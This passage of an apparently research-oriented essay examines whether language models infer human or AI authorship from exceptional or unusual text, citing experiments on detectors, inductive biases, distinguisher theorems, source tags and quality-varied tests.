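When "This article was written by" came directly after the heading, the model answered "[Sophia]". One proposed explanation is that the article had served as evidence, since it read like AI writing. The other is that a byline at the end of an article may be typical of pieces by AI. Sophia is also the name of a humanoid robot, so "[Sophia]" may not refer to a human either.

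OpenAI had fine-tuned this version of GPT-3.5 to follow instructions, and Hubinger and colleagues caution that this may have made it more likely to call itself an AI. When they repeated the test later, they got different outputs. The example is also weak evidence for the argument from quality, because the article was not especially well written. A better test would put the same unfinished byline after human and AI articles on several subjects, to separate the effect of the writing from the effects of the topic and the byline's position.

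They also asked this model whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, so an unusual date affected its judgement of the source. But it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. If a model handles clues this unevenly, we can't assume it will draw the same inference from a surprising prompt as an ideal predictor would.

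### Rare documents and average scores

A detector's average score can obscure the few documents that clearly reveal their source, which matter most here. Suppose humans and AI systems each wrote half of a collection, 1% of the documents show with certainty which of the two wrote them, and the other 99% give no evidence either way. The optimal detector classifies all of the 1% and half of the rest correctly, for an accuracy of 50.5%. The average document contains only 0.01 bits of information about whether a human or an AI wrote it, but each document in that 1% contains the full bit.

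Unusual prompts may well belong to that 1%, because people choose them for their exceptional content. A predictor could then score 50.5% on the benchmark and still assign probability 1 to AI authorship of the text it was continuing.

High scores can mislead in the same way. If a detector is right about 94% of ordinary documents and always wrong about special documents, which make up one in 10,000, its overall accuracy is 93.99%. Papers of the quality in the example make up about one in 10,000 of that corpus. Desai and colleagues' comparison of models used 860 documents, and a random sample of 860 papers would have only an 8% chance of including one of that quality.

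Most detection scores also measure how well a model judges prose, but an exceptional paper stands out for its ideas. A model can be much better at judging prose than at recognising AI ideas. Gemini 4 Argon judged prose almost as well as Claude Fable 5.2, but when people had written up a model's ideas in their own words, Gemini recognised the ideas as AI only 30% of the time, compared with 98% for Fable 5.2. Those texts were not chosen for exceptional quality, so even Fable 5.2's score doesn't show how it would judge a breakthrough.

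### What training leaves open

Two predictors can have almost the same loss and still continue a rare text as different authors would, as the example of the two-author counter that stopped at 3 and −3 showed. The same could happen with exceptional papers. If a network continued every such paper as a human would, and this added 100 bits to the loss each time, the average loss would rise by only 0.01 bits per paper, because about one paper in 10,000 is exceptional.

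Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, demonstrate the problem with a tiny language in which each string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aabb". They trained a small transformer on these strings and then gave it prompts such as "abaa", which cannot begin any string in the language because an "a" follows a "b". Such prompts have zero probability in the training data, so the loss is the same however the network continues them.

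The prompt has already broken the rule about order, but a continuation can still make the numbers of a's and b's equal. The transformer did this 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs. Reizinger and colleagues trained two more versions with an extra penalty, one that encouraged equal numbers after such prompts and one that encouraged unequal numbers. All three versions reached the same minimal test loss but differed greatly in how often they equalised the numbers. The 43.7% must therefore come from inductive biases, the tendencies of an architecture and training method to favour some solutions over others with the same loss. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) notes that it was unclear whether this behaviour was specific to transformers or to this language.

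Most real prompts are extremely rare rather than impossible. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for these prompts. They use the corpus of Xie and colleagues, in which an ideal predictor infers a document's hidden concept from enough worked examples. Another predictor can be arbitrarily close to the ideal one on average and still give a wrong answer a higher probability than the right one after such a prompt. Prompts in this format become exponentially rarer as they get longer, so the errors barely affect the average.

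The proof is a serious problem for any argument that low loss alone implies author inference on strange prompts. Its corpus has a hidden cause, and inferring that cause is the best way to predict. But the proof shows only that a bad predictor exists, and ordinary training may never find it. Reizinger and colleagues themselves emphasise that real language models do learn from examples in their prompts.

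*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) considers models that average their predictions over randomly altered versions of a text. It proves that, under certain conditions, two such models that agree on all the training contexts must also agree on neighbouring ones. This could help with a prompt that differs from familiar text by a few words. It helps less with a proof unlike anything in the corpus, because such a proof may have no close neighbours there.

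### Whether an explicit variable would matter

An explicit author variable could matter a great deal on such prompts. A network might have a variable for "human or AI" that combines evidence from quality and style and affects everything written afterwards. A brilliant argument in a human style would then push the variable towards "AI", and the rest of the paper might take on an AI's habits or even its aims. The network could make this shift without having seen that combination in training. A network with separate tendencies might instead continue the opening's human style and its strong reasoning independently.

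Karvonen's chess model offers some support for this view. The model played badly after random moves. If it did so because it inferred from those moves that the players were weak, then something like a variable for the player strongly affected how it continued games that no real players would have produced.

But a variable that works on ordinary text may not respond to the right evidence. If training linked "AI" mainly to punctuation and stock phrases, a brilliant argument might leave the variable unchanged. Even a correct variable may not help. In experiments by Mittal and colleagues, networks that had found the right variable still used it poorly outside the training range.

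A network without the variable could also continue the paper as an AI would. Matching the prompt to the most similar texts would lead to an AI-like continuation if nearly all the comparable arguments in its training data came from papers written by AIs. Or the network could track the prompt's own patterns without matching it to any known author, much as the networks Yan and colleagues trained did for unfamiliar dice. Researchers who found an explicit variable would still have to test how it responds to exceptional work.

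### Generating text and recognising it

A predictor's own output can also provide evidence of an AI author. Each token it produces becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one. If it can distinguish its own writing from real text, it may assign a higher probability to an AI author as its answer gets longer.

Hubinger and colleagues think this is likely, because recognising a good text is often easier than producing one. For example, it is easy to check that 89 × 97 = 8,633, but harder to find those factors given only 8,633. Factoring the product of two very large primes is generally assumed to be impractical.

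Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, explain why this is a particular problem for a next-token predictor. Someone writing a document about factoring can choose two primes and then multiply them to get a large number N. A predictor that has to continue the text "The prime factors of N are" must find the primes from N, and will fail once N is large enough.

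Mistakes in a document can be evidence that an AI wrote it. Suppose that AI wrote 1% of documents, and that AI documents give the wrong factors of a number 50% of the time and human documents 1% of the time. One wrong factorisation then raises the probability of an AI author from 1% to 34%, and a second, independent one raises it to 96%.

One counterargument is that text from a good enough predictor can't be told apart from real text. Cao and Vempala prove a version of this for recurrent networks. A "distinguisher" is a program that takes the beginning of a document and its next k tokens and tries to tell whether those tokens came from the training distribution or the model. If a distinguisher succeeds, one can use its outputs to lower the probability of continuations it attributes to the model, which reduces the model's log loss. So if making a network slightly larger no longer lowers its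 loss by much, no distinguisher up to a certain size can do much better than guessing.

If this held for the predictor's own ability to recognise text, its output would give it no evidence that a model wrote the text. But the theorem has three relevant limitations.

First, the theorem bounds the distinguisher's advantage averaged over document openings from the training distribution. If one in 10,000 openings is of a certain type, the model's continuations of those openings could be obviously artificial and change that average by at most 0.0001. Second, the theorem covers only distinguishers smaller than the model, so it doesn't rule out that the model can recognise its own text. It also allows the model a running time that grows faster than exponentially with k, which would be impractical in a real system.

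Third, a model that perfectly matches a corpus also matches its AI authors. If AI wrote 99% of the exceptional papers, a model that imitated the corpus perfectly would, about 99% of the time, continue an exceptional opening as an AI author would. Making generated text indistinguishable from the training data would remove the model's mistakes as evidence of AI authorship, but exceptional quality would still be evidence of it.

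### Asking for a source tag

Hubinger and colleagues propose a way to read a model's prediction about a text's source without asking it a question in ordinary language. Developers would insert tags at random points in the training documents, each made up of a special opening marker followed by the document's web address and date. The model would learn to predict each tag from the text before it. An experimenter could then cut off a text at any point, add the opening marker, and see which sources the model assigns high probability.

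If developers could also identify and tag the AI-written documents in the corpus, this method would give the probability of an AI author. It would need no post-training, and the model would already have learned what the labels meant.

Many models trained with source labels can't be used this way. Gao and colleagues left the labels out of the training loss because early experiments suggested that training on them slightly hurt performance on other tasks. *Step 3.5 Flash* initially included them in the loss, but each label came before its document, so the model could learn how common each source was without learning to infer the source from the text.

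Fan and colleagues came closer when they trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with tags after each document. One model's tags gave a two-digit score for educational quality. Given a document followed by the tag's opening marker, the model predicted the score with high accuracy. A model trained only on prediction can therefore learn from such tags to estimate a hidden property of a text.

But their tags described quality, topic or web address, not whether the author was human or AI. The scores were another program's ratings, and the corpus contained only documents that this program had rated fairly highly. The result doesn't show what a model would predict for a document better than any in its training data.

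A source tag would also let an experimenter check whether the reported author influences the continuation. Suppose the model gives an "AI" tag a probability of 0.9 at some point in a text. When the experimenter inserts that tag, the model gives "thus" a probability of 0.6 as the next word, and when the tag is "human" instead, it gives 0.2. By the mixture formula, the probability of "thus" without a tag should be 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56. If it is 0.24, the model is predicting as though the probability of an AI author were 0.1, even though it gave the "AI" tag 0.9.

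The training tags would need to cover many kinds of text. Laubrock fine-tuned a base model on a mixture that included 1,994 correctly labelled judgements of whether a human or an AI had written a German news text. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages it tended to answer wrongly. A model that learned source tags from ordinary papers could be just as wrong about unusual ones. Tags might also change the ability they are meant to measure, since Higuchi and colleagues found that labels placed before the text made models worse at inferring a hidden source from a short opening.

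Tags can also be false, which limits how well they steer a model towards human authors. Suppose one AI paper in 1,000 carries a "human" tag by mistake. Among the exceptional papers in the earlier example, 10 AI papers and 99 human papers would have that tag, leaving about a 9% chance that the author was an AI. If only one human paper in a billion were that good, the chance would be 99% despite the tag. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend that developers commit to using only genuine tags in training.

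### Raising the quality

A more direct test would be to raise the quality of a text and check whether the model predicts a different author. Hubinger and colleagues suggest showing a model an expert's and an amateur's demonstration of the same task and asking whether a human or an AI produced each. They would then check whether the answers match how good humans and AI systems currently are at that task. They also suggest telling a model that some very advanced technology exists and asking who developed it.

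Comparing an expert with an amateur may not be enough. The table shows a collection with equal numbers of human and AI texts, in which the AI writing is consistently competent but only occasionally superb.

| Quality | Share of human texts | Share of AI texts | Chance that AI wrote one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 50% | 5% | 9% |
| Competent | 49% | 94.8% | 66% |
| Outstanding | 1% | 0.1% | 9% |
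| Beyond nearly all human work | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

As the quality of the work increases, the probability of an AI author rises, falls and then rises again. An experiment that stopped at "outstanding" would miss the final rise and suggest that excellent work points to a human.

Style also has to stay the same while quality changes. In Laubrock's analysis of the chat messages, most post-trained models treated long words, many nouns and low readability as signs of AI. Expert writing often has these features, so a model might attribute it to an AI because of its vocabulary, whatever the quality of its ideas.

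Laubrock tested base models, for which the argument is clearest, but didn't vary quality. The models' answers were poor even on ordinary text. On a sensitivity scale where zero is guessing, Gemma 3 12B scored 1.64 on textbook summaries, Qwen3 8B scored −0.68 on chat messages, and the other 16 combinations of model and text type scored between −0.36 and 0.60.

He also told the models that AI had written either 20% or 80% of the texts in the study. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the prior odds of an AI author by 16, so an ideal judge's odds would rise 16-fold for every text. The base models' odds rose by less, and those of most post-trained models rose by more. The calculation for exceptional papers also multiplies prior odds by the strength of the evidence, so these results give reason to doubt that a model's stated answers would follow it closely.

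People's judgments may be a poor guide to whether a human or an AI wrote a text. In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026), readers guessed whether humans or AI systems had written Japanese haiku. Their impressions of a poem, such as how much they liked it, predicted their guesses much better than the accuracy of those guesses. A model trained on human commentary about AI writing could likewise associate quality with human authorship, even in fields where AI systems do the best work.

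Chess would suit this test because engines can measure the quality of play and the strongest games are known to come from computers. An experimenter could give a base model games of increasing strength, without players' names or ratings, and compare the probabilities it assigns to a human and a computer player. The experimenter would also need to check whether the model's predicted moves became more like a computer's, since it might assign a high probability to a computer player and still predict the moves a human would make.
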